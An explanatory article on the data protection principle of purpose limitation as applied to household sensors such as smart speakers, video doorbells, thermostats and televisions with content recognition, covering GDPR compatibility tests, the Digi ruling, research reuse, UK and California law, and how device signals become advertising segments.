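# Purpose limitation and the secondary use of household sensor data

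## Household sensors, the companies behind them and the rule on purposes

Purpose limitation is a principle of data protection law. An organisation that collects personal data must state its purpose for the data by the time it collects them, and must not reuse them in a way that is incompatible with that purpose. Lawyers call the first requirement purpose specification. A secondary use is any use beyond the original purpose, whether or not it is lawful. Function creep is the gradual spread of a system or dataset to uses it was not introduced for. The best-known modern wording of the rule is in Article 5 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016).

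Lawmakers first wrote the rule with mainframe computers and paper files in mind. It now also covers the microphones, cameras and motion detectors that people buy for their homes, where it is awkward to apply. The sensors run all day and pick up people who did not buy them. A single reading, such as one showing that somebody is in the bedroom or coughing, can be used equally well for a heating schedule or a marketing list.

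### What the devices sense and where the data go

The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), groups these products under the term consumer "Internet of Things". Its *About this guidance* applies the term to physical products that combine sensors, software, processing ability and a connection, such as smart speakers, televisions and toys. Most of what is known about the data these products send to their makers comes from the makers' own descriptions, which customers have little means of checking.

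The smart speaker is the best-documented household sensor. Its microphones are always on, and software inside the speaker compares incoming sound with the acoustic pattern of a wake word such as "Alexa". Amazon's *Alexa and Alexa Device FAQs* state that the speaker stores no audio and sends none to the cloud (the company's remote servers) until it finds a match or somebody presses a button. The speaker then streams the request and a fraction of a second of sound from before the wake word, according to Amazon's *Alexa, Echo Devices, and Your Privacy*. A more powerful model in the cloud checks the match and cuts the stream if it finds no wake word. Even so, the name "Alex" or a voice on the radio can set off a recording, which Amazon calls a "false wake". Customers who join Alexa+, the newer version of the assistant, also get a setting called Follow Up Mode, which accepts further requests without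 the wake word. Amazon concedes that this mode sometimes mistakes a remark to another person in the room for a request.

Some owners of Alexa speakers could keep their recordings out of the cloud until Amazon withdrew that option on 28 March 2025, as Reid reported in *Everything you say to an Alexa speaker will now be sent* (2025). The change concerned requests to the speaker, and ordinary conversation still stays in the room unless the wake-word software activates by mistake. Amazon's motive was partly technical. In WashU's *How Alexa is listening*, the academic Iqbal explained that speakers and phones lack the processing power to run large AI models, though he added that Apple gives its users more control over what leaves the device. Data processed locally may still reach the cloud. Certain Echo speakers can switch lights on and off without an internet connection, but they send the recording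 of the request to the cloud once the connection returns.

Cameras and video doorbells capture more. The *Australia Privacy Notice* of Ring, an Amazon subsidiary, lists video, audio, motion, temperature and ambient light. Customers without a subscription can watch a live picture, but Ring stores nothing for them. For subscribers, recording starts when the device detects motion, a visitor presses the button or the owner opens the live view. Ring encrypts the footage but by default can decrypt it. Owners can prevent this by turning on end-to-end encryption, but Mozilla Foundation's *Ring Doorbell Pro Privacy Review* found that doing so disables person detection, shared accounts and many other features. Google's Nest Hub Max display requires less of a trade-off between privacy and features. Google states that face recognition and hand gestures run on the display itself, and that only the photographs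 from the initial face set-up go to its servers.

A connected television may have a microphone in the remote control, and its maker or app suppliers can log what people watch. Some sets run automatic content recognition (ACR), software that identifies what is on the screen by matching samples to a library. If the owner links the set to Alexa, Amazon may also receive its status and usage history.

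Google's Nest thermostats measure temperature, humidity and light, and they detect movement to work out whether anybody is at home, according to Google's guide to its sensors. Whether anybody is at home is inferred data, meaning a fact about a person that is deduced from other data and not recorded directly by a sensor. A list of Nest data that Google published in 2024 also includes the times when the heating turns on and off and every manual adjustment. The thermostats regularly send these readings to Google, which has used them in ways the buyer would probably welcome. For example, it pooled light and temperature readings from many customers, found that direct sunlight distorted its thermostats' readings, and wrote a correction. Smart electricity meters similarly record consumption at short intervals and send it to the supplier, and the pattern of consumption reveals when a household sleeps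 or travels.

Wearables such as fitness trackers typically record movement and heart rate and send them to the maker through a phone app. Sleep trackers need not touch the body. Google's second-generation Nest Hub, a bedside display, detects movement and breathing with a motion sensor, and coughing and snoring with a microphone. The 2024 list includes "coughing and snoring event information", so a record of the event can matter as much as the sound. Amazon's Echo can start a routine when it detects a snore or a cough. Amazon promises that no audio leaves the device for this, but that promise does not cover what happens to the record that a cough occurred.

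Robot vacuums navigate with bump sensors and, in many models, a camera or laser scanner that produces a floor plan. The data sent to the maker varies by model, and a vacuum linked to Alexa also reports its status and usage history to Amazon. Home robots can also recognize people. Amazon's Astro, for example, can detect a person and, if the owner sets this up, identify a face.

The Nest Protect smoke alarm contains an accelerometer, which detects movement of the device. Google's sensor guide lists it as "currently unused" and included for possible later features, so the sensor is in homes before anyone has decided what it is for.

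### Who is involved

The buyer opens an account, accepts the terms and gets the privacy settings. A partner, child, lodger or dinner guest usually gets none of these, though the microphone picks them up too. Ring makes the owner "solely responsible" for complying with local law, and suggests that this may mean putting up a sign to warn visitors. Rentals can involve another party. Lexgo's *New EDPB guidelines on virtual voice assistants* includes owners of accommodation or hire cars who provide a voice assistant to customers in its list of the parties involved.

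The company that makes a device may not be the one that supplies the assistant inside it. When somebody adjusts a smart thermostat by hand, the manufacturer may keep a record of the new setting, and Amazon may also receive it if the thermostat is linked to Alexa. Deleting one company's record does not affect the other's.

App developers, whose products Amazon calls "skills", receive the text of a request but never the recording. If a customer does not name a skill, Amazon may send the request to several of them so that it can pick the one best able to answer. With Alexa+, the developer can get more than the request. In Amazon's example, when a customer wants a holiday playlist, Amazon may pass earlier chats about snorkelling gear and beaches to the music service.

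Cloud suppliers store and process the data. Amazon and Google run their own servers, while small makers usually rent space on another company's. Advertisers may benefit from recordings they never see, since a company can choose advertisements based on what a household asks for.

### Personal data, controllers, legal bases and consent

Personal data are any information relating to a person who can be identified, directly or indirectly. The definition is deliberately broad. A temperature of 19 degrees reveals nothing about anyone, but a year of thermostat settings linked to a named account shows the household's habits. Information about a guest can be personal data even if the guest has no account.

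The controller is the organisation that decides why and how to process the data, and it carries the main legal responsibility. A company that handles data on the controller's instructions, such as a hired cloud supplier, is a processor. In a house full of linked products, it can be hard to tell which companies are controllers and which are processors. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, wants the role of every party involved in a voice assistant to be clearly defined. Firms outside the EU must also follow the GDPR when they offer goods or services to people inside it, according to EUR-Lex's *General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR)*.

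A controller also needs a legal basis for processing personal data. Kennedys' *Data processing risks in the Internet of Things* lists six: consent, performance of a contract, legal obligation, vital interests, public task and legitimate interests. For household products, the relevant ones are mostly consent, contract and legitimate interests. Contract covers the processing needed to deliver the service the customer signed up for. A company relying on legitimate interests doesn't need the person's agreement, but must weigh its own interest against theirs.

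Consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, a test that the National Law Review repeats in its account of the ICO's guidance on connected products. It is doubtful that ticking a box meets this test if a new speaker won't work otherwise. Hoofnagle, van der Sloot and Zuiderveen Borgesius argue in *The European Union general data protection regulation* (2019) that the GDPR's drafters distrusted take-it-or-leave-it consent because it would have made the law another matter of clicking "I agree". They also stress that the principles of Article 5 continue to apply after a person has consented. So a company with a valid legal basis for collecting a recording is still bound by the purpose it gave.

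### Where the rule came from

In 1972 the US Department of Health, Education, and Welfare set up a committee on automated personal data systems. Frances Grommers of the Harvard School of Public Health chaired it until January 1973, when Willis Ware of the RAND Corporation took over. Most members saw little urgency at first but changed their minds after hearing more than 100 witnesses. Their 1973 report, *Records, Computers and the Rights of Citizens*, proposed five principles. One was that a person must have a way to prevent information "obtained for one purpose from being used or made available for other purposes" without consent. The committee also faced a case of what is now called function creep. The government had issued the Social Security number for one programme, but it was becoming an all-purpose identifier. The members wanted a law against using it for promotional or commercial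 purposes.

According to Hoofnagle and colleagues, Congress applied the principles seriously only to government, through the Privacy Act of 1974, and to credit reporting in the private sector. Europe extended them to nearly everyone.

On 23 September 1980 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy states, adopted privacy guidelines that split the rule into two principles. Under the purpose specification principle, in the wording the OECD reprinted in 2013, an organisation should specify its purposes "not later than at the time of data collection" and keep later use to those purposes or to others "not incompatible" with them. Under the use limitation principle, it should use the data for anything else only with the person's consent or by authority of law. The 1973 committee had given the individual a veto over any new purpose. The words "not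 incompatible" allowed some reuse without fresh consent, and there has been much argument since about how much.

The OECD guidelines were not binding, and national laws continued to differ. By 1990 the European Commission feared that these differences would obstruct trade inside the common market, so it proposed a directive, which the EU adopted in 1995. The directive contained the purpose rule in nearly its present form. The GDPR replaced the directive and has applied since 25 May 2018.

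Article 5(1)(b) of the GDPR requires organisations to collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and prohibits them from processing the data further "in a manner that is incompatible with those purposes". Further processing for archiving in the public interest, scientific or historical research, or statistics counts as compatible, subject to safeguards. A separate test determines whether any other new use is compatible.

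Much of the rest of Article 5 depends on the stated purpose. A controller may hold only the data necessary for that purpose, and may keep them in identifiable form only as long as the purpose requires. If the purpose is vague, these limits are hard to apply. The controller must also be able to demonstrate that it complies, so an outsider does not have to prove a breach.

The wording may change. On 21 October 2026 the member states agreed a negotiating position on the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the GDPR and related laws that the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) presents as simplification. The position keeps the existing definition of personal data and is meant to "streamline AI training", White reported in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. The member states will next negotiate with the European Parliament.

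### One request to a speaker

Suppose somebody in a kitchen asks Alexa for ideas for a Thai dinner. The speaker matches the wake word and streams the request. Amazon's servers check the match, turn the speech into text and send back some recipes. That is the purpose the speaker's owner had in mind, and it is over in seconds. On Amazon's own account of its practices, the recording, its transcript or the details in them could afterwards serve a number of other ends:

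- Amazon may retain the taste for Thai food and apply it when the customer later wants a restaurant.
- The developers of one or more skills may receive the text.
- Amazon may train its machine learning models on the request, so that they cope better with accents and noisy kitchens.
- A human reviewer may check whether the software understood the request, as part of what Amazon calls "an extremely small sample".
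- The recording may help to build or update a voice ID, an acoustic model that tells one member of the household from another, if the customer has created one.
- The request may influence advertising, for cooking utensils perhaps, unless the customer has switched off interest-based ads.
- Amazon may draw on it to improve other products and services.

In its guidelines on voice assistants, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) treats carrying out requests, improving the machine learning model, identifying people by voice, and profiling for personalised content or advertising as separate purposes. Profiling here means automated processing to assess or predict things about a person. The final version of the guidelines dates from July 2021, according to Cuatrecasas' *New EU guidelines on voice assistants and data protection*. The guidelines also match legal bases to purposes. A contract with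 the user can support answering a request, but the board accepts only consent for human review of recordings to improve the assistant, as CMS's *EDPB guidelines on virtual voice assistants* explains. The guidelines are the regulators' reading of the law, and a court could read it differently.

Customers have some control over their data after collection. If a customer chooses not to save voice recordings, Amazon deletes the audio after processing each request but keeps the transcript for 30 days after the last exchange in that chat. This setting also disables Voice ID. Amazon says it may continue using systems trained on a customer's data after the data have been deleted.

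## What counts as a purpose and when a new use is compatible with it

Amazon lists improving its other products and services among its uses for a kitchen request. The Article 29 Working Party, the advisory body of European national regulators that preceded the EDPB, took a position on such wording in *Opinion 03/2013 on purpose limitation* (2013). The opinion interprets the 1995 directive and does not bind the courts, but lawyers still begin with it when they apply the GDPR.

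### Stating the purpose

Purpose specification requires a purpose to be specified, explicit and legitimate.

A specified purpose is detailed enough to determine which processing it covers and which it doesn't. The Working Party said that "improving users' experience", "marketing purposes", "IT-security purposes" and "future research" usually fail this test unless the company adds detail. "To improve our services" is too vague for the same reason. Under that purpose, Amazon could use a kitchen recording to tune its microphones, study which cuisines are popular or design a new product, and it is hard to name a use that would be excluded. It is also impossible to tell how many recordings "improvement" needs or when it is complete.

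A purpose is explicit if customers, the company's staff and the regulator will all understand it in the same way. It is legitimate if it is lawful in the widest sense, including under consumer, employment and discrimination law as well as data protection law. The opinion gives the example of a shop that secretly sends different discounts to customers with Asian surnames, under a notice that mentions only "marketing purposes". That purpose would be illegitimate even if the notice described it clearly.

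How much detail a company must give about its purposes depends on the setting. A boutique that mails a paper catalogue to 200 customers can state its purpose in a sentence. An online retailer that profiles customers across Europe must also disclose the criteria behind the profiling, and a company that runs cloud-connected speakers or doorbells is more like the retailer. The Working Party thought legalistic detail could be counter-productive and preferred a short notice with a link to a fuller one. A company gains no freedom from a vague or misleading notice, because the regulator then works out the actual purpose from the facts and from what people could reasonably expect.

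Biega and Finck (2021), in *Reviving Purpose Limitation and Data Minimisation in Data-Driven Systems*, doubt that having to specify a purpose restrains companies much. They argue that a streaming service could replace "improving user experience" with "provide personalized video recommendations" and very likely pass, without changing anything it does with the data. Purpose specification would then be largely a matter of skilled drafting. They have a point, but the more precise wording restricts the company later, because a service that has written "video recommendations" can't easily claim that it meant advertising all along. Biega and Finck accept this, and regard compatible use as the much stronger constraint.

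### Minimisation, storage limits and consent

The principles in Article 5 apply together, and a company can comply with one while breaching another. A doorbell company that uses its footage only to show customers who called at the door, as it promised, complies with purpose limitation. But it breaches data minimisation if the microphone also records conversations across the street that the service doesn't need, and storage limitation if it keeps the clips for years after customers close their accounts. Consent is a separate matter because it concerns the legal basis.

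Data minimisation limits the data a company may use, even for a purpose it has stated openly. National Law Review's *CJEU Rules that Principle of Minimization Limits the Personal Data* (2024) describes a case about Meta using data on people's activity outside Facebook for advertising. The EU's Court of Justice held that a platform may not pool and analyse all the data it can get for that purpose without limiting the time period or distinguishing between types of data. So listing "advertising" in a privacy notice would not make every reading from a television or thermostat available to advertisers, even if the purpose itself were valid.

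### The compatibility test

The law prohibits incompatible uses rather than requiring compatible ones, and the Working Party read this wording as deliberately flexible. A different purpose is not automatically incompatible.

The opinion gives the example of a customer who orders a weekly box of organic vegetables. The retailer can use the address for each delivery without any analysis of compatibility. Emailing the customer offers on the retailer's own dairy products requires some analysis, and passing the purchase history to a local organic butcher requires more. In the most extreme case, the retailer secretly checks whether customers use an Apple computer or a Windows PC and gives the Windows users bigger discounts.

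For the cases in the middle, the Working Party proposed four factors. The GDPR has five, in Article 6(4), and a controller must take into account:

- any link between the original purposes and the new one
- the context of collection, especially the relationship between the person and the controller
- the nature of the data, especially whether they concern health, other protected categories or criminal offences
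- the possible consequences for the people concerned
- the existence of safeguards, such as encryption or pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes).

The list is open-ended and does not weight the factors. The Working Party wanted controllers to assess them together, so that strength on one could make up for weakness on another. *GDPR principles on purpose and storage limitation in action*, an account of a Hungarian case by the law firm Bird & Bird, describes the factors as examples and suggests that meeting even one may be enough. That is hard to accept as a general rule, because a company could then encrypt its files and reuse them for any purpose.

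The assessment depends on what a reasonable person in the customer's position would expect. Biega and Finck see two weaknesses in this standard. People understand very little about what happens to their data, so their expectations are an unreliable guide. Expectations also follow practice, so a use that would have shocked people in the 1990s may be expected today because many companies do it.

A use that fails the test is unlawful, and the company usually can't make it lawful by finding a new legal basis. The European Commission's 2012 draft of the GDPR would have allowed that for every basis except legitimate interests, even through a change in contract terms. The Working Party asked legislators to delete the clause. The final text has narrower exceptions for uses the person consents to and uses based on a law that is necessary and proportionate for an aim such as public security. The exception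 for laws came up in *Norra Stockholm Bygg*, decided in March 2023, when a party to a Swedish building dispute wanted to use as evidence a staff register that the builder kept for tax inspections. The Court of Justice accepted that national law could authorise this, provided the law met those conditions. *Quo Vadis Purpose Limitation?*, an academic comment on the ruling, argues that the wording of EU law leaves the function of compatible use open to question.

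### The Digi ruling

The most useful judgment on the compatibility test is the Court of Justice of the EU's *Digi Távközlési és Szolgáltató Kft. v Nemzeti Adatvédelmi és Információszabadság Hatóság* (2022). After a server fault in April 2018, Digi, one of Hungary's leading internet and television providers, copied the data of about a third of its private customers into a test database. It fixed the fault but forgot to delete the copy. In September 2019 an ethical hacker accessed data on around 322,000 people and told the company. The Hungarian regulator fined Digi 100 million forints, about €248,000.

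Digi challenged the fine, and the court in Budapest asked whether making the copy had breached purpose limitation. Digi argued that the purpose had not changed, because the copy kept subscribers' data accessible until the repair. The regulator argued that testing and error correction were a new purpose.

The Court of Justice of the EU held that anything a controller does with data after collecting them is "further processing", even copying them from one internal database to another. Compatibility becomes an issue only if the new purpose differs from the original, in which case the five factors reflect the need for a "specific, logical and sufficiently close link" between the two. The judges found such a link in this case because errors in a subscriber database can disrupt the service customers pay for, and customers would not be surprised that the company tests and repairs the database. Nothing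 in the file suggested that the data were sensitive or that the copying itself had harmed anyone, though the judges left the Hungarian court to check.

The storage limit, however, required Digi to delete the copy once the tests were over, and the judges treated the company's explanation that it had overlooked the database as irrelevant. Bird & Bird report that Hungary's Metropolitan Court annulled the regulator's original decision, but that the months of needless storage still counted as a breach. So a maker of household devices may well be allowed to copy customer data to fix a bug, but can still break the law by leaving the copy on a server afterwards.

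### Research

Article 5 presumes that reuse for scientific research is compatible with the original purpose, and regulators have become more generous about such reuse. In 2013 the Working Party held that research was not a general exception. A company still had to weigh all the compatibility factors and, above all, keep research data from being used in decisions about particular people. Draft guidelines that the EDPB (2026) adopted in April take the presumption more literally, so a controller reusing data for research need not run the compatibility test, even if it collected them for an unrelated purpose.

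The pressure then moves to the definition of research. The EDPB proposes six indicators:

- a methodical and systematic approach
- ethical standards
- verifiability and transparency
- autonomy and independence
- objectives that contribute to society's knowledge and wellbeing
- the potential to add to scientific knowledge or apply it in new ways.

A project that meets all six can be presumed to be research. For any other project, the controller has to show that it is research. Companies can qualify. The law firm Stephenson Harwood notes that research for profit may count, but that internal analytics solely for marketing or product promotion would not. A sleep-tracker maker would have a good claim if it studied snoring with a university and published its methods and results, but none if it studied which snorers buy new mattresses. The EDPB recommends safeguards including independent oversight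 and secure processing environments.

The Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal would write the presumption into law, so that research reuse would count as compatible "independent of the conditions of Article 6(4)" (William Fry, *EU Digital Omnibus*, 2026). EDRi (2026), a network of European digital rights groups, objects that the proposal also widens the definition of research, so that commercial AI development could qualify. If the EDPB's reading of the present law is correct, the new wording on compatibility changes little by itself, and the important change is to the definition. A draft from the presidency of the Council of the EU tied the definition to principles close to the EDPB's, including independence and verifiable results, which would partly address EDRi's objection.

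### Fresh consent, and reading data from a device

According to recital 50 of the GDPR, a compatible new use needs no legal basis beyond the one that allowed collection. A contract or a legitimate interest can sometimes cover the new use. Consent usually can't, because people give it for "one or more specific purposes" and have not agreed to one the company never mentioned. The presumption that research is a compatible use doesn't solve this problem. Pearl Cohen's *EDPB adopts guidelines on processing personal data for scientific research* explains that the original legal basis must also suit the further processing, though researchers may ask for "broad consent" when they can't yet describe their aims in full. Outside research, companies would normally ask for consent again.

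Two examples in the 2013 opinion show what asking properly for consent involves. In the first, a trekking company wants to put private holiday photographs on its website. It explains this to the people in them, collects signatures and uses only the pictures of those who agreed. The Working Party had no objection. In the second, a photo-sharing site that had promised to show pictures only to chosen friends emails its users to say that it may use their photographs for any purpose unless they remove them within 30 days. The Working Party thought consent of that kind unlikely to be enough.

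A separate rule applies when a company takes information from a device. Article 5(3) of the ePrivacy Directive, a 2002 EU law on electronic communications, is best known for cookie banners, but it covers "terminal equipment" in general, including smart speakers and televisions. A company may store information on such a device, or access information stored there, only if the user has consented after receiving clear information about the purposes. Consent isn't required for access solely to transmit a communication, or for access strictly necessary to provide an online service the user has explicitly requested. The rule applies whether or not the information is personal data, and a company can't rely on a legitimate interest instead of consent.

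When somebody asks a speaker for a recipe, sending that request to the cloud falls within the second exception. If the company wants to read the same device for another reason, it needs consent under the EDPB's guidelines on voice assistants. The board goes further in its guidelines on connected cars, where it holds that a company that has obtained data under Article 5(3) can't use the compatibility test at all for later purposes, and needs new consent or a specific law. On that reading, the five factors matter much less for household devices than the text of the GDPR suggests. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* explains that the Omnibus proposal would also amend the device rule and deal with it expressly where personal data are involved.

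### One doorbell, three new uses

Suppose a company sells a video doorbell in France. It tells customers that it records movement at their door so they can see who came, and it stores the clips on its servers. It now wants to use the clips to fix a motion detector that keeps missing visitors, to search a neighbourhood for a lost dog, and to sort households into advertising segments.

**Link.** The repair closely resembles Digi. A detector that misses visitors spoils the service the customer is paying for, and the clips show where it went wrong. The search for the dog is a harder case because both purposes involve watching the street, but the customer bought the product to see their own doorstep, not to help strangers search. In one of the Working Party's examples, a company uses footage from a security camera at its entrance to show that the receptionist is neglecting the telephone. The second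 use is probably incompatible even though it relies on the same footage. Advertising's only connection with the doorbell is that the company already holds the clips.

**Context.** A customer who has complained about missed alerts will expect an engineer to look at some recordings. But a neighbour or courier who appears in them has no contract with the company, has probably never read its privacy notice and can't choose another doorbell. The less choice people had, the stricter the assessment should be. Their lack of choice is only a weak objection to the repair, which isn't concerned with the courier. It is a stronger objection to searching everybody's footage, and strongest against building a profile.

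**Nature of the data.** All three uses start from the same sensitive data, which covers faces, children, and the hours when a house is empty, but they produce different information. The repair yields a corrected threshold, and the dog search yields a time and place. Segments would yield facts about the household, perhaps that it has a new baby or that a nurse visits on weekdays. The Working Party observed that inferences are often more troubling than the data behind them. It gave the example of a department store that predicts pregnancy from shopping habits, so that a father learns his teenage daughter is pregnant from advertisements in the post.

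**Consequences.** The repair should affect nobody, unless the company fails to delete its test clips afterwards, as Digi did with its test data. The dog search may get a dog home, but it may also reveal where the person walking the dog was at a particular time, or send an angry owner to the wrong house. Software that can search a street for an animal could also be adapted to search for a person. In the opinion's closest example of a compatible use, a vehicle registry gives a manufacturer the addresses of people with dangerous cars. That use is compatible largely because the recall protects those people, whereas the dog search benefits somebody else. In the closest example of an incompatible use, a school gives pupils' contact details to a charity that offers internet-safety classes. The aim is good, but the school could have told the parents about the classes itself. A doorbell company could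 likewise send customers a picture of the dog and let them look through their own clips.

Advertising segments could expose a household's private affairs, or lead to it seeing worse prices.

**Safeguards.** For the repair, the company could use only clips of failed detections, blur the faces, limit access to a few engineers and set a deletion date. For the dog, it could search for animals only, for a day or two, and show any match to the doorbell's owner, who then decides whether to pass it on. Safeguards help least with advertising. The main safeguard in the 2013 opinion is "functional separation", meaning that reused data must not be used in decisions about the individuals concerned. Advertisers use segments to treat households differently, so segments can't meet that condition even if the company replaces every name with a code.

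The repair probably passes if the company uses the clips only for that. Using the same clips to develop a face-recognition product would require a new assessment. The dog search is borderline when customers have opted in and see the match first, and probably fails if the company switches it on by default for the whole street. Customers' agreement is not enough to make the search compatible, because the passers-by in the footage have not consented and the five factors still apply to their images. The advertising segments fail. The Working Party thought that profiling for direct marketing would almost always need opt-in consent, which a doorbell company cannot realistically get from passers-by such as the postman.

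All of this assumes that the company can rely on the compatibility test. If the EDPB's approach to connected cars also applies to the doorbell, the dog search would need consent from the start, and the company would have to argue that the repair is strictly necessary for the service.

### California and the United Kingdom

California's privacy statute, the California Consumer Privacy Act, requires a business's use of personal information to be reasonably necessary and proportionate. The yardstick is either the purpose of collection or another disclosed purpose that is compatible with the context. Section 7002 of the regulations under the Act ties the purpose of collection to what consumers reasonably expect, and lists what shapes those expectations:

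- the relationship between the consumer and the business
- the type, nature and amount of information
- its source and the method of collection
- how specific, prominent and clear the disclosures were
- how apparent it is to the consumer that other companies are involved.

For a further purpose, the business then considers how strong the link is between those expectations and the new use. The regulations give repairing errors that impair a requested service as an example of a strong link, which matches the faulty motion detector almost exactly. Their example of a weak link is a cloud-storage company that uses customers' files to develop an unrelated facial recognition service. If the new use fails the test, the business needs consent. For most household products, the result is close to the European one. The visible difference is the prominence of the disclosures, which gives a company a clearer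 incentive to disclose an awkward use conspicuously at the time of sale.

The United Kingdom has kept the five factors, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 added a list of purposes, in Annex 2 of the UK GDPR, that are exempt from them. The list includes public security, emergencies, detecting or preventing crime, safeguarding vulnerable people, collecting tax and meeting a legal obligation. Processing that is necessary for one of these purposes counts as compatible. If the company originally relied on consent, it can use the list only if it can't reasonably be expected to obtain consent again.

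None of the three doorbell uses is on the list, but the list would change the answer in a case that the Working Party treated as clear-cut. Its 2013 opinion describes a tax authority that wants smart-meter readings to find people living in homes declared empty, and police who want them to find indoor cannabis farms. The Working Party thought both uses incompatible, and permissible only under a precise and proportionate law. In Britain, the list's tax and crime entries could now make them compatible, although the electricity company would still have to show that the disclosure was necessary and had a legal basis. The list gives certainty to companies that receive such requests, but it removes the step of asking whether householders expected their meter readings to be used to investigate them.

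### The objection that nobody can foresee useful reuse

Some critics think the rule is obsolete. Biega and Finck quote Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Yann Padova, who argued in 2016 that big data reaches its potential when it is "reused for different purposes over and over again". Lokke Moerel and Corien Prins concluded in the same year that, because of developments such as the Internet of Things, purpose limitation "will have to be abandoned". Set out in steps, the argument is:

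1. Much of the value of a dataset lies in uses that nobody had in mind when collecting it.
2. The law makes a company state its purposes precisely by the time of collection.
3. A valuable use that turns up later will therefore fall outside the stated purposes, and the company must drop it or go back to perhaps millions of people for consent.
4. Better products depend on gathering more data and reusing them more often.
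5. So the rule blocks innovation, and the law should give it up.

Biega and Finck mention that developers can use speech recordings from voice-operated devices to train software that predicts a speaker's health, a use that people are unlikely to have in mind when they ask a device for the weather.

The law prohibits incompatible uses, and an unforeseen use may still be compatible. The Working Party's 2013 opinion gives the example of a telephone company whose location data show how fast cars travel on certain roads, which helps a transport department plan traffic-calming measures and reduce deaths. Few customers would have expected this use, but the Working Party accepted it because the company effectively anonymised the data before handing them over.

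The critics' objection about exploration is stronger. The five factors are for comparing an old purpose with a new one, and a company that wants to search its data for anything interesting has no new purpose to compare. The Working Party responded by separating the search for trends from acting on individuals. With functional separation, a company may be able to explore its customers' data for patterns, even for market research. If it then wants to make offers to particular households based on those patterns, it needs their consent. This leaves a good deal of room for discovery, but only if the separation works, and Biega and Finck warn that anonymisation is often harder than it sounds.

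Biega and Finck mainly challenge the claim that more data means better products. They cite a 2008 study by Krause and Horvitz, which found that each additional piece of information about a user improved personalised search by less than the one before. Other researchers have since found diminishing returns in translation, speech and image recognition, and recommendations. Simulations suggest that recommender systems can do well on recent data alone, and that a service can shuffle search queries or product ratings between users' profiles and still personalise its results reasonably well. Biega and Finck add that removing noisy or irrelevant data sometimes improves a model. They acknowledge that a small average loss of accuracy can fall unevenly on particular users or demographic groups.

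This evidence supports data minimisation better than it supports purpose limitation. It shows that a recommender may need fewer clicks than it collects, but not that the clicks would be useless for some other purpose, which is what the critics care about. Extra data also still improves accuracy, though by diminishing amounts, so a company competing for the last percentage point will want it anyway.

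Biega and Finck give the example of an outdoor shop that collects ratings to recommend hiking gear and later starts selling hiking clothes. They suggest that if the ratings that improve its gear recommendations also improve its clothing recommendations, the shop could argue that the two uses are compatible. An engineer could measure this, which is attractive in a field with few quantitative measures. But the measurement reflects only how useful the data are to the shop, not what customers expect or how they might be harmed. The department store's pregnancy predictions could also pass this test if they made its marketing more accurate. Such a correlation is best treated as evidence about the link between purposes, and the other four factors must still be weighed.

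Biega and Finck add that reusing data from household devices is difficult because systems draw wrong conclusions about a person when several people share a device or account. They attribute the practical failures of purpose limitation mainly to vague guidance, conflicts with other principles such as fairness, the expense of removing personal data from trained models, and weak enforcement. They also note that outsiders have almost no way to check whether a company uses data only for its stated purposes.

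## How household signals become advertising profiles

Advertisers want to reach people who are likely to buy their products, so a company must process a temperature reading or three seconds of kitchen noise before it is useful to them. The company recognises an event in the raw signal, infers a trait of the household from it, places the household in an audience segment with similar households, and lets advertisers bid to reach that segment. Each step creates data that did not exist when the device made its recording, and moves further from what the owner bought the device to do.

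### From a signal to a bid

Suppose somebody asks a smart speaker to put nappies on the shopping list. The raw signal is a short recording, which software converts to text and recognises as an addition to the list. There is little to dispute so far, but the next step is a guess that the household has a baby. This is inferred data, and it may be false, because the nappies may be for a visiting grandchild. The company can then add the account to a segment such as "parents of infants", which is a list of accounts that share a trait.

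Advertisers bid later, and usually elsewhere. When a member of the household opens a web page with space for an advertisement, the page requests bids from advertisers while it loads. An advertiser that recognises the browser, or has asked to reach that segment, may bid more than it would for a stranger. Advertisers bid a price per thousand showings.

Amazon's *Interest-Based Ads* (2025), a notice for its British customers, describes how the company groups customers into segments it calls "audiences". For example, customers who recently bought running shoes may form an audience and see advertisements for athletic clothing. Amazon adds basic demographic information, such as age range, from outside firms, and pseudonymises the data before it builds the audiences. It promises not to share anybody's shopping history with advertisers, but acknowledges that they may assume that a person who clicks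 on a personalised advertisement belongs to the intended group. An advertiser can therefore infer a trait from a click without receiving any data from Amazon.

Replacing names with codes doesn't take the process outside data protection law. *Singling out people without knowing their names* (2025) argues that a company identifies a person once it can single them out, even without a name, and that targeting people by their behaviour therefore generally involves personal data. On that view, purpose limitation applies to the segment as well as the recording.

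*When Ads Become Profiles* (2025) showed that off-the-shelf language models can infer people's private attributes from the advertisements they have seen. Anyone who can log those advertisements can therefore infer some of the traits behind them.

### How a television recognises a programme

Automatic content recognition (ACR) is the best-documented example of the early steps. In *Watching TV with the Second-Party*, Anselmi, Callejo and colleagues (2024) liken it to Shazam, the app that identifies a song from a few seconds of sound. ACR has four stages.

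1. **Sampling.** The television's operating system captures the picture, and sometimes the sound, at short intervals. LG's documentation gives an interval of 10 milliseconds, and Samsung's gives 500.
2. **Fingerprinting.** The set reduces what it has captured to a fingerprint, a code calculated from the content, and sends that to a server in place of the picture. LG's sets contacted the server every 15 seconds and Samsung's every minute, which suggests that they send fingerprints in batches. At the documented rates, an LG batch would cover 1,500 captures and a Samsung batch 120.
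3. **Matching.** The server compares the fingerprint with a library of films, advertisements and live channels. A match tells the company exactly what was on the screen. A family's holiday video should match nothing, much as a human fingerprint identifies only people whose prints are already on file.
4. **Joining.** The company attaches the result to an identifier. Anselmi and colleagues found that ACR traffic was the same whether or not the viewer had logged in, so they assume that the system relies on the television's advertising ID, its internet address or both.

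Phones and laptops usually share an internet address with the television in the same home, so a company that knows the address can connect what was watched on the television with advertising on another screen. LG's settings include an agreement on "cross-device advertising", which suggests this kind of linking.

The company can use a household's viewing history to infer traits and build segments. A set that often shows cartoons at seven in the morning probably belongs to a family with small children. Anselmi and colleagues warn that sending a code does not make the data anonymous, and that viewing habits can identify a person. The history also combines the viewing of everyone who uses the set, so one person may see an advertisement chosen because of what another watched.

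### Why makers want the money

A manufacturer sells a television once but can earn advertising income from it for years. Viewing data make that advertising worth more because they help advertisers choose households and measure whether a campaign reached them. Samsung, LG, Sony and Vizio adopted automatic content recognition (ACR), which collects these data, between 2012 and 2014. Texas has since sued several television makers over it.

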